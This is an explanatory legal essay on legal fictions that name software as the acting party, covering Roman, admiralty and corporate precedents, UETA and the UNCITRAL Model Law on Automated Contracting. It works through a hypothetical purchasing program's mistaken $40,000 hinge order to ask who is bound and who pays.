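# Legal fictions that treat software as the acting party, and who answers for what it does

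## What a legal fiction is, and what it means to say that software acts

A legal fiction is a statement that courts or legislatures treat as true for a limited purpose, although everyone involved knows it is false or unproven. In a 1774 case described in Meacham's *Are legal fictions still useful?*, the island of Minorca counted as part of a parish in the City of London so that an English court could hear a claim that arose on the island. Several modern bodies of law now describe software as the party that acts. American contract statutes refer to "electronic agents" that make contracts, some traffic codes name a driving system as the operator of a car, and market rules record an algorithm as the source of a trade. Software cannot pay a bill or respond to a summons, so under each of these rules a legal person has to answer for what it does. A legal person is a human being or organisation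 that can own property, owe duties, and sue or be sued.

For example, the owner of a joinery workshop might use a program that tracks her stock and reorders whatever is low. One night, while she is asleep, the program misreads a product code and orders 4,000 brass hinges in a size she has never used. The supplier's computer accepts the order, a van leaves with the hinges early the next morning, and the supplier wants payment by breakfast. Nobody decided to buy those hinges. The owner had set a budget and a list of approved suppliers, a software company had written the program, and the supplier's staff saw only the label on the box.

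Four questions help with a case like this. Does the legal rule name the program or the workshop owner as the one acting? To which person does it attribute the act? Whose knowledge, intention or recklessness counts, given that the owner was asleep and the programmer had never heard of her? And who pays or is punished? The rule can name the program as acting and still make the workshop owner pay, and much confusion about software in law comes from inferring one answer from the other.

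Attribution links an act carried out by software to a human being or an organisation. If a court attributes the order to the workshop owner, the order is hers, just as if she had typed it. Liability, the duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, does not always follow. She might still owe nothing, say because the supplier knew that a two-person workshop had no use for 4,000 hinges and kept quiet. People can also be liable for acts that nobody regards as their own. When a delivery driver on his rounds carelessly knocks down a cyclist, his employer pays because of its relationship to him, even if it chose and trained him well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.

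Meacham counts vicarious liability among the fictions, and quotes a description of it as "what is done by one being taken as done by another". That wording fits attribution better. When an employee's careless driving injures a cyclist, the wrong is usually understood to remain the driver's. The cyclist can sue him too, and the employer is only liable alongside him. Vicarious liability therefore needs a wrongdoer who owed a duty of care and broke it, and it is doubtful whether a purchasing program can be one.

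### Fuller's account and Bentham's objection

Most later writers on legal fictions start from Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher whose articles on the subject from 1930 and 1931 became a book in 1967. He defined a fiction as either a statement that someone puts forward while wholly or partly conscious that it is false, or "a false statement recognized as having utility". Meacham and the encyclopedia entry *Constitutional Fictions* both reproduce this definition. It separates fictions from lies, which the speaker wants others to believe, and from mistakes, which the speaker believes himself. The judge who says that Minorca is in London neither believes it nor wants anyone else to believe it.

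Fuller thought a fiction dangerous only when people believe it. According to *Constitutional Fictions*, he compared fictions to the working assumptions of physics, a scaffolding that bears no essential weight and that lawyers can remove once it has served its purpose. "The program ordered the hinges" is such a fiction. A supplier's lawyer can say it harmlessly while seeking payment from the workshop. It becomes dangerous when someone believes it and concludes that, because the program placed the order, the owner did not.

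In a preface he wrote in 1822 for *A Fragment on Government*, the English philosopher and law reformer Jeremy Bentham defined a fiction of law as a wilful falsehood, told to steal legislative power for people who could not or dared not claim it openly. He had judges in mind. A judge who pretends that something is true changes the rule without admitting it and without a vote in parliament. Meacham quotes Bentham's remark that fiction is of use to justice "exactly as swindling is to trade". William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* Bentham was attacking, was milder. He found fictions troublesome but useful, subject to the maxim that "no fiction shall extend to work an injury". If that maxim applied to software, nobody could use a clause naming a program as the actor to leave an injured person without anyone to sue.

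Bentham and Fuller disagreed less than Bentham's attacks on legal fictions suggest. *Fuller on legal fictions* (Quinn, 2013) attributes Bentham's objection to the use of fictions in deceptive argument, and finds that in some contexts both men accepted that a fiction can be useful when people employ it knowingly. They disagreed about whether fictions can be replaced. Bentham's technique of paraphrasis explains a sentence about a fictitious thing through sentences about real ones, while Fuller rejected the attempt to replace fiction with truth. For statements about software, Bentham's technique seems more useful because anyone can try it. A reader can rewrite "the program ordered the hinges" until every duty and payment in it belongs to some person. The original sentence was a harmless abbreviation if this works, but if some duty or payment can't be assigned to anyone, the sentence was hiding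 that gap. The four questions are a rough way of doing this.

### Definitions, presumptions, metaphors and deeming clauses

A legal fiction differs from a definition and from a presumption. A statute that says "vehicle" includes a bicycle is giving a definition, which fixes the meaning of a word and makes no claim about bicycles that could be false. A presumption does make a claim, for example that a properly addressed letter arrived. The claim may well be true, and a court accepts it without evidence until somebody disproves it. A fiction stays in place even if it can be disproved.

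Oza, in *Fictions in Legal Reasoning*, defines a legal fiction as a knowingly false assumption that has effect in a legal proceeding and that the participants may not disprove. He gives the example of a pickpocket in 1598 who faced automatic hanging for a first offence. Clergymen were spared hanging for such crimes, and the courts accepted the ability to read as proof that a man was one. The court therefore asked the pickpocket to read a psalm, which he had memorised, and pretended to believe he was a clergyman. Testimony that he was not one would have been irrelevant.

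Metaphors have no such effect. A journalist can write that a trading algorithm panicked, and nobody's rights change.

A deeming clause is a statutory sentence that makes one thing count as another, such as "the system is considered the operator". Drafters often put it among the definitions, which it resembles, but it is a fiction enacted by the legislature if "operator" elsewhere in the statute means somebody who holds a licence and pays fines, because the sentence is then false of any computer. Some drafters write "deemed" but let people prove the contrary, which makes the clause a presumption. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, to whom Oza replies, would have denied that a deeming clause involves any fiction. In his view, the legislature attaches to one case the consequences it already attaches to another, and asserts nothing about the facts.

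Kelsen's account is attractive for deeming clauses, because the legislature could always have written out the rule in full. Bentham's complaint that fictions steal legislative power mostly doesn't apply, because the legislature itself creates the fiction. Fuller's worry still applies, because readers can mistake the clause for a factual finding about machines.

They are more likely to do so with software than with Minorca, because "the program ordered the hinges" is partly true. The program did send the message, and a log would show it. The legal part, that the program made an offer and meant to take on an obligation, is false or at least unproven. *Spirits in a Material World* (Kerr 1999), an early study of contracts made through software, identified two obstacles: electronic devices are not legal persons, and they cannot form the intention to enter into legal relations. The wording of the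 sentence does not separate the fact from the fiction. No one believed that Minorca was in Cheapside, but many people who watch an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision) haggle over a price will feel that it means what it offers.

### The slave with a fund

Roman lawyers faced a similar problem with slaves, who ran shops and made bargains but were legally property. A slave could neither own the goods he sold nor be sued by a creditor. The remedy was the peculium, a fund that a master let a slave hold and manage. It legally belonged to the master, though people commonly called it the slave's. W. W. Buckland wrote in *The Slave as Man* (2010), a chapter that first appeared in 1908, that the fund's existence made it "more or less safe to deal with him".

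The rules survive in the emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection, translated into English in Scott's *The Digest or Pandects* (1932). A person who had done business with a slave could sue the master up to the value of the peculium. The jurist Pomponius explained that the fund consisted of what the master had set aside, regardless of the slave's own accounts, and that the master could enlarge it, shrink it or take it away. It could contain land, goods, claims against third parties and even other slaves. The master first deducted what the slave owed him, on the theory that he would have been quicker than anyone else to collect. If a fund was worth 100 gold pieces and the slave owed his master 30, a wine merchant with a bill for 90 could recover at most 70. The cap had exceptions. A master who drained the fund by fraud was liable for doing so, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in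 *Operational Agency* that a master who had directly ordered the transaction was liable for the whole of it.

Under this rule, the slave was treated as the one who traded, and the creditor had a claim against the master without any pretence that the master had made the bargain. In the terms used above, that is liability with very little attribution. The master's state of mind hardly mattered. He needed only a general idea of what was in the fund, and the jurist Pedius held that a creditor could sue even an owner below the age of puberty, because the creditor had not contracted with the child. The master lost the net value of the fund, plus anything he had received from the deal. For wrongs such as theft, the victim could bring a separate kind of lawsuit, in which the master either paid the damages or handed over the slave.

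Creditors disliked the cap. In about 222, a man called Callistus asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could sue a slave's owner for the amount above the cap, according to Zwalve's *Callistus's Case*. Modern scholars are more interested in the cap's commercial advantages. *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, by Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, presents the slave-run firm, which sometimes had several co-owners, as an indirect way to get limited liability.

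Andreas Fleckner, whose abstract appears in Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on the Peculium* (2013), argues that no surviving source shows anyone using the peculium to organise a larger venture and that its rules suit such ventures badly. He asks whether it was primarily a way of making gifts to people under someone else's legal power. This is a serious objection to treating the peculium as a ready-made Roman company for robots. The Digest still supports the narrower point that a creditor could reach a capped fund through the master, whatever the size of the business.

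### The ship as the offender

On 30 June 1840 the brig Malek Adhel left New York on a trading voyage, armed with a cannon and commanded by Joseph Nunez. Over the following weeks Nunez stopped one ship after another, for reasons his first mate could not explain, and fired on several of them. He charged a Portuguese captain twenty dollars for a shot Nunez had fired at him. An American warship seized the brig in Brazil, and the United States asked a court to confiscate it under a piracy act of 1819. The government admitted that the owners had never contemplated or authorised what Nunez did.

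The owners lost the ship anyway. In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the U.S. Supreme Court held that under the act the vessel "is treated as the offender", regardless of the owner's conduct. The justices explained that admiralty courts had long proceeded this way "from the necessity of the case", because they saw no other adequate way to suppress the wrong or secure compensation for the victim. A court could seize a ship in the harbour even though its owner might be overseas and its captain might have no money.

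The justices also knew that ships commit no crimes, which makes their reasoning a clear example of the conscious falsity in Fuller's definition. They quoted an earlier opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, who conceded that inanimate matter can commit no offence but answered that the crew sets the ship in motion and the master guides the crew: "The vessel acts and speaks by the master."

Here the brig is the named actor, although Nunez and his men committed the acts. Those acts bound the owners' interest in the ship without becoming the owners' own acts. The justices considered the captain's state of mind and held that hatred or a wanton abuse of power was enough, even if he did not want plunder. The owners lost the brig despite their innocence, but the court returned their cargo because of it, so their property loss was limited to the brig's value. The 1819 act divided the proceeds between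 the government and the captors, so the Portuguese captain received none of them. In collision cases, the same doctrine directly benefited the injured party by making the ship "the best and surest pledge" for compensation. The people on board could still be punished, because a separate section of the act made piracy a capital crime for whoever committed it.

### The corporation

A corporation, like a ship, has no mind. Marshall, in an 1819 case that Mukherjee and Chang cite, called it "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", with no existence outside the law. People can collect damages on the basis of corporate personhood, so it is more than a metaphor, though Meacham classes it as one. Unlike the slave and the ship, the corporation has legal standing of its own, which legislatures and courts gave it. It owns property, makes contracts and appears in court under its own name.

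Attribution therefore runs in the opposite direction from the cases of the slave and the ship, where a creditor started with the named actor and traced responsibility to an owner. Employees and officers act, and the law attributes their acts to the company. Mukherjee and Chang describe two ways it does this. Under respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", a company is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs. The Supreme Court extended this to crimes in 1909, in a prosecution of the New York Central railroad. Under senior-officer attribution, a court treats a high official's intention as the company's.

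Either way, the state of mind comes from a human being. The company pays out of its own assets, and its shareholders can ordinarily lose only what they invested. Punishment fits a company less well because it cannot be imprisoned, and scholars still disagree about whether fines punish or deter it adequately.

### What software lacks

In each of these arrangements, there was property behind the pretence that a creditor could reach. The wine merchant had a master with a fund, the government had a brig at anchor, and the railroad had a treasury. The purchasing program has no property from which the hinge supplier could be paid. It may have permission to spend from a bank account, but the account belongs to the workshop. Under current law, as Mukherjee and Chang put it, an AI system is mere property, with no rights, no duties and hence no direct liability, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes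 against treating it as a person. A supplier who sued the program would be suing a piece of property instead of its owner.

Seizing the program, as the navy seized the brig, would not help much either. A brig is a single valuable object whose owner feels its loss, whereas the workshop owner could install another copy of the program the same afternoon. The program also has no money to pay a fine and no body to imprison. Deleting or retraining it may be a sensible precaution, but it is hard to see whom that would punish apart from the people who were using it.

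The comparison with Roman slavery also fails at a more basic level. Roman law denied legal standing to slaves, who had knowledge and intentions like anyone else, whereas software has no mind, or at least none that has been proven. The programs Kerr described in 1999 sorted email and picked out news articles. Today's AI agents do vastly more, but a court that needs to find knowledge or intention must still look for it in a person, such as the workshop owner, the programmer, or perhaps the clerk who noticed an odd order and let it through. If the court finds it in no one, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

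A legislature could give software a fund of its own, modeled on the peculium, and some writers would go further and make AI systems legal persons. The people who drafted the first electronic commerce laws in the 1990s took a simpler approach. According to Kerr, the general rule in their drafts treated an automated device as a mere extension of the people and companies behind it. Under that rule, the order for 4,000 hinges would be the workshop's own from the moment the program sent it.

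## Electronic agents: how contract law binds people to what software agrees

A contract needs two parties who agree to the same terms, which common-law lawyers call *consensus ad idem*, or a meeting of the minds. When the workshop's program orders hinges from the supplier's computer overnight, no person on either side has seen the terms, and neither machine has a mind that could agree to them. If courts applied the phrase literally, either side could back out of the deal the next morning because nobody had agreed to anything.

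Courts judge agreement by outward conduct. Kerr quotes the classic English statement in *Smith v. Hughes* (1871) that someone who behaves as if he accepts the other side's terms must keep to them, whatever he privately intended. This rule is enough for a vending machine, whose owner chose the terms of every sale in advance by setting the price and stocking the shelves. Kerr thought the rule fails when a program makes offers its user neither knew of nor predicted, because the user has done nothing that looks like assent to them.

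This seems a little too quick. The workshop owner did install a purchasing program and connect it to a supplier, who could reasonably conclude that she would stand by its orders, or at least the ordinary ones. Kerr gives a reason to hold her to them. The 1934 English case *L'Estrange v. Graucob* held that people who sign a contract without reading it are normally bound by it, because others will rely on the signature. Someone who sets a program to work creates the same kind of reliance, and she can control the risk better than the supplier can. Kerr admits that the analogy weakens when a computer receives the order, since a computer doesn't rely on anything, but in the hinge case people had relied on the order and packed a van by morning.

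### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

In July 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for American states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. Nearly every state has since enacted it. Its modest purpose is to stop courts from refusing effect to a record, signature or contract merely because it is electronic. The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. It leaves ordinary contract law in place, so most of the hard questions about software still fall under that law.

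Under section 2, an electronic agent is a program or similar automatic tool that starts transactions or answers electronic messages without a person checking each step. The workshop's purchasing program clearly fits this definition. The drafters gave two examples in their official comments. A customer who orders a book from a website is dealing with the bookseller's electronic agent. When a carmaker's computer orders parts and the parts maker's computer confirms the order, each side has an electronic agent.

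"Agent" does not have its usual legal meaning here, and lawyers still argue about whether it should. In the official comment, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool, and reason that people are responsible for the results of their tools because a tool has "no independent volition of its own". They assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, but thought it conceivable that, during the Act's useful life, programs would "act autonomously, and not just automatically". Such programs might learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and courts could then interpret the definition "accordingly".

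The comment does not explain what that would involve. The natural reading is that a program that learns is still an electronic agent, so the Act continues to apply to it. Today's AI agents would then be covered by a statute written for stock-ordering software, and their users would answer for them on the same terms. But the justification is weaker for a program that learns. It may still have no volition, but its user has less idea of what it will do than the owner of a hammer or a vending machine does.

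Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which sounds circular when the dispute is about whose act it was. The official comment explains that a person's acts include those of her electronic agent. One of the drafters' examples is almost exactly the workshop's situation: a computer issues a purchase order when it receives certain information about inventory. The drafters conceded that the rule might seem obvious, but they wanted to make sure that records were attributed to "the person operating or programing the machine" and not to the machine.

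That phrase leaves a question open, because the person who operates a program today has usually not programmed it. The workshop owner bought hers from a software company. The better reading is that the order is the workshop's, since the comments refer to the tool "of the person" and the order went out in the workshop's name. She could still dispute this by showing that an intruder had sent it. Under Section 9, either side can prove the facts in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. Even when the order is hers, its legal effect depends on the context, any agreement between the parties, and other law.

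Section 14 removes the objection that nobody agreed. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. An individual can also form one with an electronic agent, for instance by clicking a button she is free to ignore and knows, or has reason to know, will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the terms in both cases. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* enacts this text with hardly a change.

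According to the official comment on section 14, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". The workshop owner's state of mind counts, but only as it was weeks earlier, when she configured the program and switched it on. She intended then to buy hardware in modest quantities, and had no intention about 4,000 hinges. The law treats her general willingness to trade through the program as willingness to make this specific purchase.

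German lawyers have reached a similar position without a statute. Kern, in *From Code to Consent* (2026), reports that the prevailing opinion in Germany treats AI as the user's tool, on the theory that anyone who puts such a system to work shows a general intention to act and to make contracts. Relying on this general intention does no harm when a program places routine orders correctly, but it is harder to justify when the user would have refused the order had she seen it.

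### Errors by people and errors by programs

Section 10 of the Act contains three rules about errors. The first applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting mistakes and only one of them follows it. The party that followed the procedure can avoid the effect of an erroneous message if the other party would have caught the error by following it too.

The second rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, for example by typing 1,000 instead of 100. She can undo the order if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the goods, and not have benefited from them. A seller can prevent such claims by adding a confirmation screen. Kerr doubted that this would help consumers much, because they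 are used to clicking "yes" without reading.

All other errors fall under the general law, including the law of mistake. The drafters put errors made by electronic agents in this category. They call these "system errors" in the comment on section 10, and the second rule doesn't apply to them. A person whose electronic agent makes an error therefore has to rely on how the courts have applied the law of mistake, without the statutory way out available to someone who makes an error while dealing with a machine.

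In 2000, Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN. Congress took its definition of "electronic agent" from the uniform act without material change, according to Whitaker's *ESIGN & the UETA* (2001). Under E-SIGN, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when an action is legally attributable, so a court has to look to other law, usually the state's version of section 9. E-SIGN therefore removes one objection to the hinge contract but does not determine whom it binds.

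*Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, describes the law underlying electronic transactions as well established, even though AI agents are new. That is fair when the issue is whether software can form a contract at all, but much less true when the software does something its user never wanted, a problem Kerr raised soon after the commissioners approved the uniform act.

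### The argument for a defence of malfunction

Kerr distinguished two ways this can happen. The program may malfunction, or it may work as designed but make a bargain nobody foresaw. He illustrated the second with a "super-agent" that runs purchasing for a factory. It monitors stocks, negotiates with suppliers and places orders, while balancing the need to keep inventory low, maintain production and favour certain suppliers. As stocks fall, it bids more urgently. Sooner or later, some combination of these priorities will lead it into a contract that is logical but that no manager would have signed, and an engineer who examined the program afterwards would find no bug.

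Kerr thought the uniform act did not adequately address either problem. The attribution rule would hold the user to the contract, and the special protection for errors covered only human errors. He was most troubled by the seller who realises that the user would never have consented and hurries to accept. Ordinary contract law has remedies for such sharp practice, but Kerr feared that attribution would block them, because if the law treats the program's offer as the user's own, there is no mistake to correct.

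The official comment about system errors meets part of this objection by sending such cases to the law of mistake. But it doesn't explain whose belief was mistaken when only a program handled the order. It's also unclear whether a program has made an "error" if it did what its designers built it to do. Kerr preferred a provision in a companion draft, the *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, under which no contract would have existed if the program's operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake or the like". But he pointed out that the draft didn't define "electronic mistake". His own solution was to borrow limits from the law of agency.

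A broad defence would let the workshop owner cancel any order that surprised her. She could keep the orders that happened to favour her and cancel the rest, while the supplier carried the risk of a program it had not chosen and could not inspect. Kerr saw this danger in Roman law. He describes a rule under which a master was bound by a slave's contract only if he had authorised it, so a cunning master could send a slave out to bargain and hold the other party to the deal without committing himself. A defence against a seller who knew that something had gone wrong is harder to object to, because such a seller relied on the order in bad faith, if he relied on it at all.

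### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model statutes that countries can enact with or without changes. It adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a Guide to Enactment that explains each of the ten articles. The Model Law defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can act without requiring human review or intervention. The system may or may not be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. This wording covers AI agents without mentioning them.

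Article 5 does much the same as section 14 of the American act. Nobody may deny a contract validity "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it. The word "sole" leaves every other ground available, such as fraud, illegality, or a clause requiring a manager to approve large orders. The article also protects individual actions by the system, such as making an offer, choosing a delivery date or rejecting an insurance claim.

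The drafters wrote "action" rather than "decision" because, as UNCITRAL explains in paragraph 50 of the Guide, "decision" might imply that automated systems have an independent will. The system generates the outcome of a decision-making process, and the decision maker is whoever deployed that process. So when an insurer's software turns down a claim, the insurer has made that decision. The drafters avoided "autonomous" for the same reason. They were more careful than the American drafters, who used "agent", an established legal word for a human representative, and then had to explain in a comment that they meant a tool.

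#### Who uses the system

Article 7 attributes a system's actions to people. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure governs between them. Otherwise, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not in itself a reason to deny attribution.

It is not always obvious who uses a system. Paragraph 66 of UNCITRAL's Guide directs courts to look objectively for the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors may include:

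- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usages and the established practices of the parties.

Suppose the software company runs the workshop's program on its own servers and updates it every week. UNCITRAL's earlier *Model Law on Electronic Commerce* (1996) attributed a message to a person if they, or someone acting on their behalf, had programmed the system that sent it. That rule fits poorly when thousands of customers rent the same program. Article 7 attributes the order to whoever used the program to buy hinges. Here that is the owner, who switched it on, set its budget and would have received the goods. The software company has more technical control, but according to the Guide it doesn't matter who counts as the system's operator, and the user need not know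 about each operation.

The answer would be less clear if the software company also chose the suppliers and earned a commission on every sale. Control and benefit would then be divided between the company and the workshop, and the Guide doesn't say how to weigh the factors. The contract's purpose would probably still point to the workshop, since the software company would not use the cabinet hinges itself.

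#### What attribution leaves open

In UNCITRAL's Guide, attribution links the output to a person, not to the system itself, and does not determine the legal consequences (para. 60). It also has nothing to do with the person's state of mind (para. 68), so a user who complains that she never expected the order must turn to other rules, such as the law of mistake.

The working group that prepared the text considered a separate rule about state of mind. One suggestion was that a user's state of mind could be inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which she put it into operation. This closely resembles the American comment about programming and use. The group left the rule out because national laws differ too much in what they require, and judges will have to identify the relevant facts case by case. A contract may depend on whether someone knew of a defect, intended to waive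 a right or acted in good faith. Under the Model Law, proof that the workshop's program sent a message does not prove any of these things about the workshop's owner.

Liability is separate too. Paragraph 71 describes attribution as ordinarily a preliminary step before a court applies the rules on liability.

#### Unexpected actions

Article 8 comes closest to the defence that Kerr wanted. It is optional, and the drafters put it in square brackets because some of them thought it unnecessary, or even harmful if it interfered with national contract law. By default, a business that uses an automated system bears the risk of its output. However, the other party cannot rely on an action by the system if the user "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

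The first condition is objective, so a user's testimony that she was surprised is not enough to satisfy it. What she had learned about the system's design and operation may count, although UNCITRAL recognises that users might not understand such information. During the drafting, an action was described as unexpected if the user, knowing of it from the outset, would have made no contract or only one on fundamentally different terms. Proof of what the other party actually knew, or of what a reasonable person in its position would have known, can satisfy the second condition.

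According to the Guide, article 8 covers programming errors, transmission errors, interference by outsiders, and unexpected results from systems that work as designed. That includes both the malfunctioning program and Kerr's logical super-agent. The article does not settle who has to prove what, which could decide many cases, because a software company may hold the evidence about the program while the seller holds the evidence about what it knew. The parties can also contract out of the article.

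Under Article 10, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule "on the sole ground that it used an automated system", unless the law provides otherwise. The drafters considered obliging operators to ensure that their systems complied with the law, but dropped the idea when they shifted their focus from operators to the contracting parties. UNCITRAL intends the article to cover breaches of contract and of other rules, such as data protection law. The article creates no new liability, and if a rule requires intention, someone must still prove it.

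#### Adoption

The Model Law is a template that binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Kern had no national adoption to study in 2026 and expected enactment to take some time. She also warns that optional provisions like article 8 make uneven adoption likely.

Uneven rules are a particular problem across borders. Kern imagines a buyer's AI ordering parts from a foreign seller whose own law does not recognise such orders, and argues that the seller could always invoke that law to deny the contract. In the European Union, however, the Rome I Regulation allows this only if it would be unreasonable to judge the seller's conduct by the law of the contract. Two countries that both recognise such orders may still treat an unexpected one differently. The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most countries, with a 2023 statute that, according to Kern, gives legal capacity to "modern technological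 means" but leaves the business owner accountable and liable for what they do.

### Terms that parties can adopt themselves

Businesses can address automated contracting in their own contracts without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute, an association that drafts proposals for legal reform, is working with UNCITRAL on clauses that companies can copy. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) present them in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, a working draft dated 28 May 2026 that the Institute has not yet approved. Like Kern, they expect legislation to take time. The terms are meant for framework agreements between two trading partners, or for the rules of an online marketplace, and bind only those who accept them.

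Like the Model Law, the draft attributes an action to the party that uses the system. Its main addition is a choice of definitions for an "unexpected outcome", which the Model Law leaves to a general test of reasonableness. The parties can define it as an action outside the parameters or purposes in their contract, as an action they could not reasonably expect, or as one that deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. They can then choose among four consequences. In the first, the user is not bound by the unexpected action. In the second, she can object promptly, after which the two sides review the action and may agree to release her. The other two require prompt notice, and one expressly removes her protection if she is late.

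These choices shift considerable risk between the parties. Under article 8, the user is released only if the other party knew or should have known that something was wrong. If the contract uses the third definition and releases the user automatically, the other party's knowledge is irrelevant. A seller who accepts that combination takes on the risk of settings on someone else's computer, and should ask for a lower limit on orders or a higher price.

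The draft protects the seller in other ways. Each party promises that its system's settings match any parameters specified in the contract. The parties can also list which systems are eligible, and agree that anyone who uses a different one bears the legal effects of that system's actions and compensates the other side for losses. Kern worries that less experienced businesses will struggle to negotiate such clauses, and suggests that an international body could write model contracts for them. The Institute's draft partly does this, but a small workshop would still have to choose between the options, and a large supplier will often make that choice for it.

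### An order for 40,000 dollars

In a version of the hinge order with prices, the owner told her program to restock within 500 dollars. The hinges cost 10 dollars each, so she expected to buy 50 at most, but the program ordered 4,000 for 40,000 dollars. The supplier's computer accepted at two in the morning. She and the supplier had no framework agreement.

Suppose first that the supplier sells mainly to builders' merchants, has never dealt with the workshop before, and regards an order of this size as routine. Under the American act, the two programs formed a contract and the order is attributable to the owner. The protection for individuals who make errors doesn't help her, because the program that erred was her own. She could still turn to the law of mistake. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a party who alone was mistaken can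 generally avoid the contract if she does not bear the risk of the mistake and either the other party had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. This supplier had no reason to know of the mistake. The owner chose the program and gave it the power to buy, so a court would probably leave the risk with her.

She may not have to pay the full 40,000 dollars. If she rejects the hinges and the supplier properly resells them for 36,000, damages under American law are usually the 4,000-dollar difference, plus the supplier's incidental expenses and minus any costs it saved. Hinges made to an unusual size might sell for far less, which would increase the damages.

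Suppose that a clerk at the supplier reads the order at six in the morning. He knows that the workshop has two employees and has never spent more than 300 dollars. He guesses that its software has gone wrong, and tells the driver to set off before anyone there wakes up. American law should release the owner, since the supplier plainly had reason to know of the error. Her lawyer still has to identify a mistake that was hers and not just the program's. The most plausible one is her belief that the program would stop at 500 dollars. It is less certain that such a belief is the right kind of mistake. The Singapore courts faced a closely related question about trading programs in *Quoine v B2C2*.

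In a country that had enacted article 7 but not article 8, the outcome would depend on national law in much the same way. The order would be the owner's whether or not the clerk knew, however unexpected it was, and the local law of mistake would determine whether it stood. Article 8 would make her case easier if the clerk knew. She could point to an order 80 times her limit, which she could not reasonably have expected, and to the clerk's instructions to the driver. The supplier could not then rely on the order, even to claim that a contract existed, and nobody would have to decide whether she had made a mistake while asleep. If the supplier suspected nothing, she would meet the first condition but not the second, and the order would stand.

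The intermediate case is probably more common than either of these. No clerk looks at the order, but the supplier's database contains five years of small purchases by the workshop, and the program attached the 500-dollar limit to its message. The test under Article 8 is what the supplier could reasonably be expected to have known. There is a good argument that a business holding this information should have noticed, because otherwise it could improve its legal position by removing the clerk. A supplier with 20,000 customers would reply that nobody can be expected to read every field of every order. The attached limit seems a stronger argument than the past purchases, since small customers do sometimes win large jobs.

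The owner's knowledge can also count against her. If the program had already exceeded its limit twice that spring, or if its manual described the limit as a target, she could reasonably have expected another overspend, though perhaps not one of this size. She might then be unable to rely on article 8 even against the dishonest clerk, and would have to fall back on the law of mistake or good faith. UNCITRAL's Guide supports asking only whether the user could have expected this particular action in the circumstances. A supplier might argue more broadly that users should expect surprises from any AI agent, because everyone knows they are unpredictable, but that would make article 8 useless for the systems that prompted it.

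Under the Institute's terms, the answer would depend on which boxes the parties had ticked. If they had chosen the third definition with automatic release, and the contract let the owner set her own limit, the order would not bind her even though the supplier suspected nothing. If they had instead made release depend on prompt notice, she would need to write to the supplier soon after finding the van outside.

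### The claim against the software company

If the order stands, the owner will want to recover her loss from the company that sold her the program. The American act has no rule about this, so her claim depends on the licence, any warranties, and the law of negligence or product liability. Kerr thought that responsibility for an unintended transaction might sometimes be better placed on the developer than on the user, particularly after a malfunction, but a rule that attributes the transaction only to the user does not make the developer responsible.

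The Model Law deliberately leaves open whether the user has a claim against a service provider over the system's design, commissioning or operation. Its drafters knew that businesses increasingly use systems run by third parties, over which they have little control. UNCITRAL states in paragraph 62 of the Guide that the text does not affect any such claim, so the Model Law preserves any claim the user already has without creating a new one.

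A claim against the software's seller may not be worth much. Software licences often cap the seller's liability, for example at one year's fees. If the workshop owner pays 600 dollars a year and owes the hinge supplier 4,000, such a cap, if enforceable, would leave her with 3,400 dollars of the loss even if she proved that the spending limit was defective. If the program worked as the licence described but did something unforeseen, she may have no claim for breach at all. Consumers could be better protected under separate model rules on digital assistants, which the European Law Institute adopted in 2025. According to Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, those rules also cover the contract under which the consumer obtains the assistant. However, they are only a model for legislation, and the workshop owner was buying for her business, not as a consumer.

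## Tool, agent or person: three ways to classify software that acts for someone

Contract statutes treat the workshop's purchasing program as its owner's tool. Some lawyers would rather treat it as her agent, or even as a legal person, and the choice could affect whether she owes the 40,000 dollars for the hinge order. If the program is a tool, the order is the owner's own, and she owes the price unless the law of mistake releases her. If it is her agent, she owes the price only if it had authority to place the order or reasonably appeared to have it. If it is a legal person, it can owe money itself, so the supplier might have to collect from the program, which may have no money.

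### The program as a tool

Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, defend the tool classification with what they call the instrumentality principle. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person she represents, whereas someone who uses an instrument acts herself, through the instrument. Their example comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. A man trains his dog to fetch beer from a neighbourhood shop and pays the shop afterwards. If the dog one day fetches beer without being told to, the man owes the shop for it, and nobody has to suppose that the dog had authority to buy it.

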